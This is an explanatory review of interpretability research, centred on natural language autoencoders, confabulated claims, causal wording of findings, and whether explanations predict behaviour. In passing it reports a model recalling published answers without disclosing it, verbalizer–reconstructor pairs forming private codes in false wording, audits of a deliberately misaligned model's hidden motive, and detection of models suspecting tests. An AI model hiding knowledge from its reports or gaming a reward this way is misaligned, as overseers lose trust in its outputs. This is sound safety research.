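1. The verbalizer receives an activation $h$ in place of a word in its prompt and writes a reading $z$, which consists of four or five short passages.
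2. The reconstructor receives only the reading and produces an estimate of the activation, $\hat h(z)$.
3. Training rewards the verbalizer for readings that lead to good estimates, and teaches the reconstructor to make better estimates from them.

The verbalizer's reward is essentially the negative squared distance between the activation and the estimate:

$$r(h, z) = -\lVert h - \hat h(z)\rVert^2$$

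The usual measure of quality is the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h(z)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation $\bar h$, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Training from scratch doesn't work because the verbalizer has never been given an activation in place of a word, so at first it writes nonsense. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start, training both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which reads a passage and describes the features a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. These summaries are guesses, since Opus has no access to the activation. During the main training, a penalty for straying from this starting style helps keep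 the readings in ordinary English.

An activation oracle answers a question, and the question can hint at a plausible answer. An NLA gets no question, so its readings can raise possibilities that nobody thought to ask about. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The readings mentioned Russian long before the reply began, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

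### Why false sentences can earn a full reward

Anthropic's plain-language announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), defines a good explanation as one that leads to an accurate reconstruction. The reward formula does not measure whether the explanation is true. If a verbalizer wrote "cats" for every text about dogs and "dogs" for every text about cats, the reconstructor would learn the swap and its reconstructions would be just as accurate, even though every one of those explanations would be false.

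An experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, came close to this. The researchers asked Claude for false statements about each passage instead of its best guesses, used them for the warm start, and then trained the NLA as usual. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the NLA warm-started on false statements reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the ordinary one. A language model judged only 0.7% of the first NLA's claims plausible, and only 7.6% of the ordinary NLA's.

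One likely reason is that a reading that hints at the last few tokens of the text can score well whatever else it contains. Even when told to lie, Claude usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the text, and it reached an FVE of 0.64.

The experiment shows that a high FVE can't be used as evidence that a reading is true. It used only one small model and a fifth of the usual number of documents, so it doesn't show that ordinary NLAs are as unreliable as the one with the false start.

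### What happens when someone checks the claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extract the checkable claims and judge each one. About 64% of claims about themes were right, compared with 28% of claims that named an entity and 24% of claims about specific details. False claims were usually related to the text. For a passage on Korean historical records, the reading included a historical source that the passage didn't mention. For a rhyme involving a carrot and a rabbit, the reading included a made-up quotation, "Wearing my white jacket".

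The researchers also tested two possible signs that a claim is true. The first is whether the claim recurs across readings. They produced readings at the last ten tokens of each text and counted how many of the earlier readings repeated each claim from the final one. Claims that recurred were more often true.

The second is the effect of a claim on the reconstruction. They deleted one claim at a time and measured how much the error grew:

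$$\Delta(c) = \lVert h - \hat h(z \text{ without } c)\rVert^2 - \lVert h - \hat h(z)\rVert^2$$

On average, deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Among false claims, deleting related ones worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. Both differences were noisy, and the researchers describe the reconstructor as only a weak check on any single claim.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, explain the deletion result differently. They argue that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim's wording is to the activation, and that true claims matter more only because they tend to be closest. The order of the results fits this view, but it would also fit a reconstructor that was somewhat sensitive to truth. Distinguishing between these explanations would require comparing true and false claims that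 are equally close to the text.

### Does the reconstruction depend on the claim?

Dingeto (2026) ran a test close to this comparison in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*. The test replaces one specific claim in the reading with an alternative, such as a different university, and leaves the rest unchanged. If the reconstruction score falls by more than a set threshold, the claim counts as grounded, meaning that the reconstruction depends on it.

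In readings from Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded. The readings as a whole scored 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Paraphrasing them barely changed the score, but masking their content words lowered it drastically. Most of the score therefore seems to come from the readings' general topic.

The 2% is a lower bound. In Dingeto's control, the test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the test is equally insensitive to specific claims, the true figure is closer to 7%, which is still low. It is low partly because many details aren't in the activation. A separate classifier recovered specific facts from the activations about a third as well as it recovered the general topic. If a detail is missing, the verbalizer can only guess it or leave it out, and the reward doesn't favor leaving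 it out.

A claim can also be grounded and false. Dingeto trained small NLAs on texts made from templates, so the truth of every claim was known. In all five runs with standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which false wording carried real information between them. One code used a claim about something that came after the activation in the text, so the activation couldn't have contained it.

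Testing with an independent reconstructor, one with no prior exposure to that verbalizer's output, revealed the codes. The share of coded claims that were grounded fell from between 53% and 89% with the original reconstructor to between 8% and 23% with the independent one, while true claims stayed grounded. This check would be worth adding to any study that deletes or changes claims.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing readings, shuffling them and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so they found little evidence of codes. But a paraphrase or translation keeps the facts in a reading, so if "Loyola" had come to stand for "Cornell", it would still do so in French. Their test can rule out codes that depend on exact wording or order, but not codes made of false facts. It is unknown whether large NLAs develop such codes.

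### Do readings become less accurate during training?

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures of confabulation. A judge model splits the free-text reading into claims, checks each against the source text, and marks it as supported, contradicted or unsupported. The measures don't count predictions about later text or claims about hidden computation.

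$$\text{assertion risk} = \frac{\text{contradicted claims} + \text{unsupported claims}}{\text{all assessed claims}}$$

Confabulated token coverage is the share of the reading's tokens that belong to contradicted or unsupported claims. "Coverage" here does not mean the range of inputs used to test an explanation.

The table gives the results for four NLAs that Anthropic released. For the last column, a second judge saw only the reading and had to pick the text's true continuation from ten options.

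| Target model | Assertion risk | Confabulated token coverage | True continuation picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93% | 75% | 98% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83% | 68% | 97% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76% | 55% | 98% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76% | 57% | 99% |

A reading can be very informative even when most of it is false. One source text explains that Jonn Hart is a stage name and gives the singer's real name, Di'Jonn Grizzell. The reading correctly conveyed that the text was revealing someone's real name, but it gave three wrong names, "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". It would help someone looking for the topic but mislead someone looking for the name.

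Lek and colleagues also retrained NLAs for three open models and found that confabulation rose as reconstruction improved, with correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the correlations are for an index with two parts:

$$I(t) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{R(t)}{R(0)} + \frac{D(t)}{D(0)}\right]$$

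$R$ is the assertion risk, and $D$ is the number of writing defects (such as garbled or repetitive sentences) per reading. Late in training, the assertion risk had risen by at most 11 percentage points, to around 80%, which is no more than about 1.2 times its earlier value. Writing defects had at least roughly doubled, so most of the rise in the index comes from worse prose. The Claude NLAs' prose also deteriorated.

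The remaining modest rise in false claims is probably real for small models, because the ordinary NLA in the false-start experiment also got worse, with plausible claims falling from 21% after the warm start to 7.6%. Claude models are much larger, and their NLAs started from summaries by a stronger model. The judges also differed. Some of the texts in the later study were very short, like the sentence about Jonn Hart, so almost any detail added in a reading would count as unsupported. Running both judges on the same NLA throughout its training would show which of these differences matters.

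### Claims about what the model is thinking

All the error rates so far are for claims about the text the model was processing. A reader who has that text needs those claims only to judge how reliable the reading is. The useful claims are about the model itself, for example that it suspects it is being tested or is planning a rhyme.

Šekrst and Geld separate the part of a reading that identifies an activation from the part that characterizes it. In their example, a reading mentions words such as "sorry" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The mention of "sorry" may be enough for the reconstructor to recover the activation. If the second claim were instead that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new words changed the reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld recommend publishing the two parts in separate fields so that readers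 can see which one the score supports.

One proposal is to report the error rate on checkable claims as a lower bound on the error rate for claims about the model's thinking. That rate is a useful warning, but calling it a lower bound is too strong. For example, the claim that the model suspects a test is fairly general, and general claims about the text were right much more often than specific ones. No one has measured the two kinds of claim on the same scale, so claims about thinking could be wrong more or less often than the average checkable claim.

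One way to test a claim about the model's thinking is to edit the claim and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, and the readings at the end of that line suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" and related words in the reading to fit "mouse", then used the reconstructor to estimate an activation from each version. Adding the difference between the two estimates to the model's activation often made it end the couplet with "mouse" or "house", although the method worked only about half the time.

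In a second experiment, a prompt asked for an odd number but indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the readings, and steering with the difference, produced more odd numbers. This is stronger evidence than the rhyme, since the edit didn't mention odd numbers. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation influences the choice, but not that it must be a belief about rewards. It could also represent the instructions, or a tendency towards a particular output. The behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

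A model's suspicion that it is being tested is harder to verify, because nobody can observe it directly. The researchers compared tests with real use, steered the model towards and away from the idea of a test, and rewrote test prompts to look more realistic. The share of transcripts in which a reading mentioned a test moved in the expected direction each time, though some of the changes were within the noise. The researchers warn that this measure isn't calibrated. A transcript counts if any one of 50 readings mentions a test, so a figure of 20% doesn't mean the model thinks there is a 20% chance it is being tested.

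Bazzani and Mossing built tests in which the truth about the model is known, or nearly so. They used Qwen3-8B as the target model.

- **Unstated knowledge.** The text reveals something about its author indirectly, such as age group, historical period or native language. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, Qwen answered more accurately from the readings than from the text itself.
- **Invented facts.** Qwen had to look up information that it couldn't get, and the researchers kept the cases in which it silently made something up. A judge then looked for signs of this in the readings, such as "mock license records". It raised a false alarm on only about 1% of readings from honest transcripts.
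- **Influence of a hint.** In 30 multiple-choice questions, a mark showed the right option, and in the 31st it showed a wrong one. If Qwen picked the marked option but answered correctly without the mark, the hint had caused the error. A judge tried to tell these cases from errors that Qwen made either way.

Scores improved least on the hint test, which checks explanations of why the model did something. They stopped rising after the first 100 of 500 training steps, and none of the researchers' changes to the method clearly helped. The researchers suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. If so, a statement that the model chose an answer "because of" a hint deserves less trust than a statement that the answer is made up.

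Longer training made some readings less useful. Mentions of the method behind a maths answer and clues to a book's historical period became more common at first, then declined, even though the reconstruction reward kept rising. Testing an NLA on the kind of claim that matters is therefore safer than choosing the version with the best FVE.

A reading with many errors can still help someone choose between specific possibilities. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tests whether a monitor can use a reading to pick the true account of an activation from similar false ones. Invented details do little harm in this test if the true claims distinguish the right account from the others. In an auditing exercise, Anthropic had agents look for the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with NLAs found it 12% to 15% of the time without access to the model's training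 data, while agents without NLAs found it less than 3% of the time. Both results support using readings to generate leads that someone then has to check.

### Training for fewer false claims

A verbalizer rewarded for making true claims can meet that goal by becoming vague. Bazzani and Mossing found this when they penalized false claims throughout training. For a notice about a Korean language event, the ordinary NLA named two wrong universities. The one trained to avoid false claims wrote "Academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation", which avoids the error but tells the reader much less.

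Adding the reward only at the end, for 50 steps after the usual 500, worked better. Claude Opus 4.8 scored each reading from 1 to 9, checking its claims against the text and its predictions against four possible continuations. Vague claims received almost no credit. Accuracy improved substantially, while the vagueness score rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. The one clear drawback was that the readings became less likely to mention a concept the researchers had added to the activations. This may be a sign that the NLA was learning to describe the text rather than the model's internal state.

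Lek and colleagues avoid judging truth during training and change the reconstruction task instead. They point out that the usual reward can ignore true information. When activations have length 1, the lowest average error that a single estimate $u$ can achieve is

$$\min_{\lVert u\rVert = 1} \mathbb{E}\,\lVert H - u\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\lVert\mu(z)\rVert$$

where $H$ is an activation compatible with the reading and $\mu(z)$ is the average of all such activations. Imagine four equally likely activations that point right, left, up and down. A true reading that rules out up and down leaves right and left, which average to zero. The lowest error is 2 with or without the reading, so the reading earns nothing.

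Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the reading. Suppose the noisy copy points between right and up. The reading rules out up, so the activation must point right. The reward measures how much a reading helps remove noise at many noise levels, so the true reading in this example now earns credit.

| Assertion risk | Standard training | Flow-NLA |
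|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 72% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 78% | 61% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81% | 73% |

The readings remained about as informative and had fewer writing defects, but most of their claims were still unsupported. Like the old reward, the new one doesn't measure whether claims are true. The researchers caution that other differences between the runs may explain part of the gain.

In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) train a model to rebuild the source text from an activation, with extra reward for correct names and numbers. On clinical summaries, the model invented patient names far less often than models trained to answer questions. But after four rounds of this training on Llama-3.1-8B, 28% of the outputs consisted largely of repeated phrases, up from under 1%.

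Dingeto trains the target model together with small classifiers that keep chosen content easy to read from its activations. In a version of Pythia-160M trained this way, 44% of the words that a new verbalizer attributed to the text were actually in it, compared with 6% for an ordinary version of the model. A separate classifier could also check those claims, ranking true ones above false ones 96% of the time. The method is useful only for content chosen in advance, and only to developers who can train the model. It also shows what a model stores, which may differ from what it uses.

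### Annotating a reading claim by claim

Until training solves the problem, a reader needs to know whether each claim held up when checked. The ordinary NLA's reading of the Korean language notice is a good example. Bazzani and Mossing print only the end of the notice, which mentions Cornell gift cards and recognition for students who completed three years of Korean. The text stops mid-sentence, where the Korean Language Program says it hopes to "raise awareness of".

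The claims, their specificity and the verdicts in the table come from the actual reading and notice. The last two columns are invented, since the researchers didn't publish those measurements. Recurrence is the number of readings at the nine previous tokens that contain the same claim, and the last column is the increase in reconstruction error from deleting the claim.

| Claim | Specificity | Support in the text | Recurrence | Effect |
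|---|---|---|---|---|
| A university event about Korean language or culture | Theme | Supported | 9 of 9 | +15% |
| It takes place in the US | Theme | Supported by the mention of Cornell | 7 of 9 | +2% |
| A UC Berkeley student group is behind it | Entity | Contradicted | 1 of 9 | +1% |
| It promotes a club at Loyola Chicago | Entity | Unsupported | 5 of 9 | +4% |
| The group holds cultural lunches | Detail | Unsupported | 0 of 9 | 0% |
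| It is meant for Korean students from China | Detail | Unsupported | 0 of 9 | 0% |
| The organizers want to raise awareness | Detail | Supported | 1 of 9 | +5% |
| The text breaks off after "awareness of" | Detail | Supported | 0 of 9 | +20% |
| Korean culture, language learning or international students come next | Prediction | Not assessed | 2 of 9 | +3% |

Four of the eight assessed claims fail, so the assertion risk is 50%. This figure depends on how the annotator divides the reading into claims. The reading presents the hope to raise awareness as a quotation, but the quoted words aren't in the notice. Counting the quotation as a separate claim would raise the risk to five in nine, or about 56%. The beginning of the notice might mention the lunches, so the annotator needs the whole text before calling a claim unsupported.

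A claim's recurrence across readings and its effect on the reconstruction can both mislead. The claim about "awareness of" is true, but it can't recur because those words have only just appeared. The Loyola claim is wrong but recurs, which can easily happen because neighbouring activations are similar and the same verbalizer reads them all. The actual reading mentions Loyola twice. Deleting Loyola also hurts the reconstruction in this example, perhaps because naming any American university moves the estimate in the right direction. Testing with an independent reconstructor would show whether the effect is specific to this pair of models.

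The annotator can check the prediction by letting the target model continue the notice several times and counting how often the predicted topics appear. A claim about the model's reasons would need an experiment, such as editing the claim and steering with the difference. Until someone has run such an experiment, the annotation should call the claim a hypothesis.

A researcher can also use these annotations as calibration data, grouping claims from the same NLA by specificity and recurrence instead of by score. For Opus 4.6, grouping by specificity alone would give a confidence of about 0.64 for a theme and 0.24 for a detail. Those numbers don't apply to the Qwen reading or to claims that no one can check against the text.

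## How strongly may a finding about internals be worded?

A label such as "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" has no verb linking it to the feature, so readers supply one. Some will take it to mean that the feature fires on that text, others that it represents an idea or controls what the model does. Each reading needs different evidence, and detection, fuzzing and simulation support only the claim about when the feature fires.

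### A ladder of claims

*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about model internals using a three-rung scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its example is a model's refusal of harmful requests.

- **Association.** Certain activations go with refusal. This supports "refusal is decodable from this layer", but not "this layer computes refusal", because something earlier in the model might cause both.
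- **Intervention.** Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses. This supports a claim about that change on the tested prompts. It doesn't show that the activations are *the* refusal mechanism, since other routes may work as well.
- **Counterfactual.** On one particular prompt where the model gave harmful help, a particular change would have made it refuse. This supports a claim about that one run.

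Evidence from one rung of the causal ladder doesn't justify a claim on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues describe counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable. That seems too pessimistic for simple cases, because researchers can run a model on the same prompt with and without a change, whereas a doctor can't observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. It is much harder to show that a component was necessary, or that nothing else could have served the same function.

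The table words a claim about the "stop" feature at four levels. The figures are invented.

| Claim | Wording | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Active | "On Wikipedia excerpts, the feature fires on 'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't', and on little else." | Precision and recall on that kind of text |
| Causes | "On 200 pleas to continue, switching the feature off cut the share of replies that agree from 80% to 50%." | An intervention, compared with the same change to random features |
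| Represents | "The model uses this feature to represent being told to continue." | Evidence for both claims above, and tests that rule out other meanings |
| Holds elsewhere | "The same is true in chat and code, and in three other models." | The same tests, repeated in each setting |

Saying that a model "represents" a concept needs more evidence than saying that a direction "causes" a behaviour, even though "represents" sounds more modest. If adding a direction to the activations reliably makes a model more polite, researchers can use it to control the model, but the direction may mix several concepts or push the model in a way that its own computation never does. Before saying that the model represents politeness in that direction, Joshi and colleagues would want the effect to carry over to other kinds of text, leave unrelated behaviour unchanged and combine sensibly with other interventions.

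The "stop" feature would fail at this level. It doesn't fire on "keep going" or "don't quit", so it can't be how the model represents being told to continue in general. A researcher would miss this if every plea in the test set contained "don't stop", because the word and the idea would always appear together.

"Holds elsewhere" can apply to any of the other claims. A researcher might know that a feature fires on the same words in five kinds of text without knowing anything about its effects. The reverse also happens. In Huang and colleagues' intervention test, labels about when neurons fire were mostly a poor guide to which neurons mattered.

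### How often does the wording go too far?

Joshi and colleagues audited 186 claims from 50 papers. Each claim got one rung for its method and one for its wording:

| Rung | Methods | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1, association | Training a classifier on activations, recording when features fire | "correlates with", "fires when" |
| 2, intervention | Replacing or removing activations, steering | "causally affects", "mediates" |
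| 3, counterfactual | Tests of necessity or uniqueness | "encodes", "represents", "computes", "the circuit" |

A claim has a gap if its wording is on a higher rung than its method. For example, if a classifier can predict sentiment from the activations and the paper concludes that "the model encodes sentiment", the gap is two rungs.

Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 53.5% had a gap. The gap was one rung for 41.1% of the scored claims and two rungs for 12.4%. The rate was almost the same in abstracts as in the rest of the papers, so lack of space doesn't explain the gaps.

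| Type of paper | Papers | Average share of claims with a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit discovery | 16 | 64% |
| Locating where a model stores knowledge | 3 | 50% |
| Other | 19 | 47% |
| Evaluation and benchmarks | 5 | 45% |
| Applied work | 7 | 35% |

Several of these groups are too small to rank reliably. But a plausible cause of the high rate for circuit papers is that they typically describe interventions on a few components and then state that these components "perform" a task or are "the circuit" for it.

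Claude Opus 4.5 annotated the claims for the main figures with human oversight, and then seven language models, including Opus again, coded every claim with a fixed prompt. Joshi and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.66 for methods but 0.56 for wording, below their preset target of 0.6. All seven models agreed on whether there was a gap for only 48% of the claims. The gap rate ranged from 34% with DeepSeek V3 to 66% with Mistral Large, and it was only 42% on Opus's second run, so "roughly half" is a loose estimate.

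It also depends on what "encodes" means. The audit puts the word on the top rung, but Joshi and colleagues' checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association claim. An author who followed the checklist could end up with a two-rung gap in the audit. Hedging wouldn't help, because the audit deliberately codes "may encode" the same as "encodes". The aim was to measure what someone skimming an abstract might take away.

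The audit measures the risk of misreading, and Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the rate as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy. One of the papers they used to calibrate the annotators described "fully reverse-engineering" an algorithm, which counts as a gap, yet several groups have replicated its results.

A second paper with the short title *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) reports a smaller audit that supports the same conclusion. Two people coded 30 papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. Authors often offered a good test score as causal evidence instead. Some of the exact counts again depended on the coding rules. Lin and Liu want authors to say whether a claim is causal, explain how the evidence supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and state how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed.

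### Other training runs and other models

A feature's number in an autoencoder means nothing in another model, so it isn't obvious what it would take for a finding to carry over. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways in which components of two models can correspond:

- **Function:** they do the same job.
- **Position:** they are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth.
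- **Development:** they appear at a similar point in training.
- **Relations:** they connect to other components in the same way.
- **Configuration:** their weights or activations have a similar geometry.

Trott tested position and development on a very simple case. An attention head is a component that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one, dividing its attention among them. Some heads attend mostly to the token just before. If $a_i$ is the share of its attention that a head at token $i$ gives to the token before, the head's score on a text of $n$ tokens is the average of these shares, leaving out the first token, which has no predecessor:

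$$\text{score} = \frac{a_2 + a_3 + \dots + a_n}{n-1}$$

Trott computed this score on ten English stories for four sizes of Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size had nine training runs, which used the same data but different random starting points. Trott examined each run at 16 stages.

The heads appeared at about the same point in training, but not always in the same layer. In all four model sizes they emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens, and a single curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variation in the strongest head's score. But in the smallest model, the heads formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others, and the layers matched even less well between sizes. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and more sharply.

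The scores over training also had an average correlation of 0.95 between models of different sizes. But any two curves that start low and then rise will correlate strongly, so the shared timing of the rise is better evidence.

These results are still on the lowest level of the ladder. Trott acknowledges measuring where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's predictions. The models also share an architecture and training data, which makes agreement more likely. Trott chose an easy case on purpose, reasoning that if findings don't generalize here, they are unlikely to generalize in harder cases.

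One objection is that automated tools can analyse each new model from scratch. Trott replies that researchers would still need a vocabulary for how models resemble each other. For published labels, though, the objection matters in practice, because relabelling a model is often easier than proving that old labels still apply. A published label should therefore be limited to a named model and layer until someone has checked whether it applies to others.

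### When an agent agrees with the experts

Agents that run their own experiments could produce evidence for the higher levels of the ladder. The agent that Haklay and colleagues built on Claude Opus 4.1 can inspect a head's attention, see which next words a layer's activations favour, and replace activations with ones from another prompt. In one task, the target model must continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To test whether a head was specific to giving, the agent wrote a new prompt, "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to". It also replaced the people with a company and a client.

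Haklay and colleagues compared the agent's explanations with published ones for six tasks, using GPT-5 to match them. They report that the agent seemed competitive with human experts, but they give several reasons to be cautious about this result.

A published explanation may be wrong or incomplete. One head in Pythia-160M had been labeled a "previous-token head", the kind Trott studied, but on 150 texts from the Pile it gave the previous token the most attention in only 42% of cases. If answers were graded against the published label, an agent that copied it would score better than one that noticed the problem.

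The agent may also already know the answer. When the researchers asked Opus 4.1 about the Mary and John task, it listed the published components by layer and head number. It never mentioned during the analysis that it recognized the task, so its reports gave readers no reason to suspect that it did. On another task, it didn't recall the published answer but guessed a similar one without running any experiments.

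The researchers mixed the agent's experimental results with scrambled ones to test whether it used its evidence. Accuracy on the Mary and John task fell substantially once the scrambled share exceeded 70%, so memory alone can't explain the agent's performance. Accuracy hardly changed below that level. The agent may have still detected the pattern in the remaining real results, or it may have filled in the gaps from memory.

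Their alternative test needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. The researchers swapped the weights of every pair of heads and used the size of the change in output as the distance between the two. They then scored the agent's groupings from −1 to 1, based on whether heads in the same group were closer to each other than to other heads.

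| Source of the groups | Range of average scores over five tasks |
|---|---|
| Random | −0.28 to −0.18 |
| Agent | −0.13 to 0.07 |
| Human experts | 0.02 to 0.21 |

The agent's groups were better than random on every task, but on average worse than the experts'. Even the experts' groups were only weakly separated, and on one task they scored 0.02. The test also doesn't check the wording, because heads can belong together even if the description of what they do is wrong. Haklay and colleagues present it as a proof of concept.

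### Do explanations help to predict behaviour?

Someone who reads that a model did something *because of* a feature of the prompt should be able to predict what happens when that feature changes. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this called CHIVE, in which an agent looks for odd behaviour in a model's replies to mostly real user prompts, edits the prompts, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

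In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a script containing a function `randomNum(max, min)`. Its replies usually gave the range of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. The misleading parameter names caused the error, which fell from 26 of 30 replies to 1 after the agent renamed them `a` and `b`.

A second model, the predictor, then reads the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimates the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. The edit changed the frequency by at least 50 points in the true cases and by at most 15 in the false cases. The predictor works either from the conversation alone or with up to five calls to one interpretability tool. The table gives the predictor's AUROC on 1,294 cases from Gemma-3-27B.

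| Evidence | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With a natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With labels of active features | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two made Gemini clearly worse. Results for a second target model were similar. More tool calls and better prompts made no difference.

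The tools' outputs often mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never contained a claim that one caused the other. The natural language autoencoder's readings contained such a claim in three of 479 true cases. Vaguer hints of a causal link appeared in 47% of true cases and 30% of false ones, but they gave the predictor almost no information beyond what was already in the conversation.

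Readings can also suggest the wrong cause. When a user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool described in the prompt, and the behaviour disappeared when the agent changed that default. The predictor had instead concluded that Gemma was drawing on its general knowledge, because the readings at the lookup were about famous streamers and xqc is one. The readings may have described the activation correctly, but they didn't justify a claim about what caused the lookup.

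Earlier tests found these tools useful for uncovering behaviour that researchers had trained into a model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such training leaves unusual content in the activations, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the prompt. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually already in the prompt, so naming it gives the predictor little new information.

They also question how much the tools contribute when researchers use them to generate ideas. They gave two older Claude models descriptions of four behaviours from the original paper on natural language autoencoders, including the Russian replies to English prompts. For every behaviour, each model named the published cause within its first three guesses at least 60% of the time. But a guess isn't evidence, and a reading can still help researchers choose among guesses.

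CHIVE has important limits. Its predictors could only read activations, because changing them would come close to running the experiment. All the behaviours had causes that editing the prompt could reveal, and nobody knows how high a perfect predictor would score. Even so, the result shows that a report shouldn't give a description of what is active as the reason for a behaviour without a further experiment. The labels and readings may have been true, since a true description can be redundant.

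### Are features real things?

*Reify This* (Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht, 2026) argues that interpretability repeats the old mistake of reification, or treating an abstraction as a thing. Its main comparison is with intelligence testing. Early psychologists used factor analysis, a method for summarizing correlations, to reduce the results of many mental tests to one number, *g*. They then treated *g* as something real that caused the results. But factor analysis will extract a factor from any set of measurements, even a mixture of boat speeds and cat whiskers.

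Weatherby and colleagues regard the sparse autoencoder as a modern form of factor analysis. They argue that researchers first mistake its statistical summaries for concepts inside the model. Researchers then have a language model name these "concepts", which in their view automates a step where a person might have asked whether they mean anything. In one of their examples, the sentence "Homer takes us on an epic journey" had the label "numeric values and related words".

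Careful wording and testing can deal with bad labels. Whether a feature fires on numbers is a factual question, and a test on suitable texts would show that the Homer label is wrong. The essay gives a few striking examples but no error rate, and most of the failures in Parkhamchuk and Payne's hand check were subtler than those examples.

The comparison with *g* is also weak in one respect, because researchers can raise a feature's activation and watch what happens, which psychologists couldn't do with a person's *g*. When Anthropic's researchers fixed the activation of a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude said that it was the bridge. The essay describes this experiment but treats it as a cherry-picked example. The experiment supports the word "causes" for that feature under that intervention, but not "represents".

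The objection is stronger when it concerns the features themselves. Even a writer who says only that "this feature fires on 'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" assumes that the feature is a sensible unit. Korznikov and colleagues got similar label scores from autoencoders with partly random directions, so a good label is not evidence that a feature is a sensible unit. CHIVE adds some support to the objection, because the labels might have helped to predict the model's behaviour if they had described its real concepts.

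Joshi and colleagues offer a partial answer by comparing descriptions of a model to coordinate systems, which can describe the same shape with different numbers. On this view, researchers can claim to know whatever stays the same across descriptions, without claiming that any one of them lists the model's true parts. For the "stop" feature, this suggests training several autoencoders from different random starting points and checking whether each finds a feature that behaves the same way. If only one does, the accurate wording is "this autoencoder has a feature that ..." rather than "the model has a feature that ...". Even if all of them do, the feature could still be a stable summary rather than one of the model's true parts. Barez and colleagues list the relation between interpretation and truth among the field's open problems.

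Weatherby and colleagues would not accept better wording as a remedy. They argue that language models keep turning associations into apparent discoveries whether or not anyone believes a particular one, and that only a change in the technology and the society around it would help. The essay supports this much broader claim mostly with social theory and anecdotes, such as one about a man who came to believe through conversations with ChatGPT that he had invented a new field of mathematics. It does identify a real weakness of careful wording, which works only while readers can see it. If a database keeps the label but drops the sentence around it, each reader has to guess how strongly the finding was worded.

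## What should the record published with an explanation contain?

One way to keep careful wording attached to a label is to publish a record with it. The record would have fixed fields that a database can store, search and export with the label. AI developers have had a similar format for whole models since 2018, and medical researchers have had one for diagnostic tests since 2003. Experience with both suggests that a template alone does little. Writers fill in the easy fields and neglect the limitations, and reporting seems to improve more when somebody checks the entries.

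### Model cards

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that every released model come with a model card, a document of one or two pages. The card's nine sections cover the model's details, intended use, relevant factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations and caveats.

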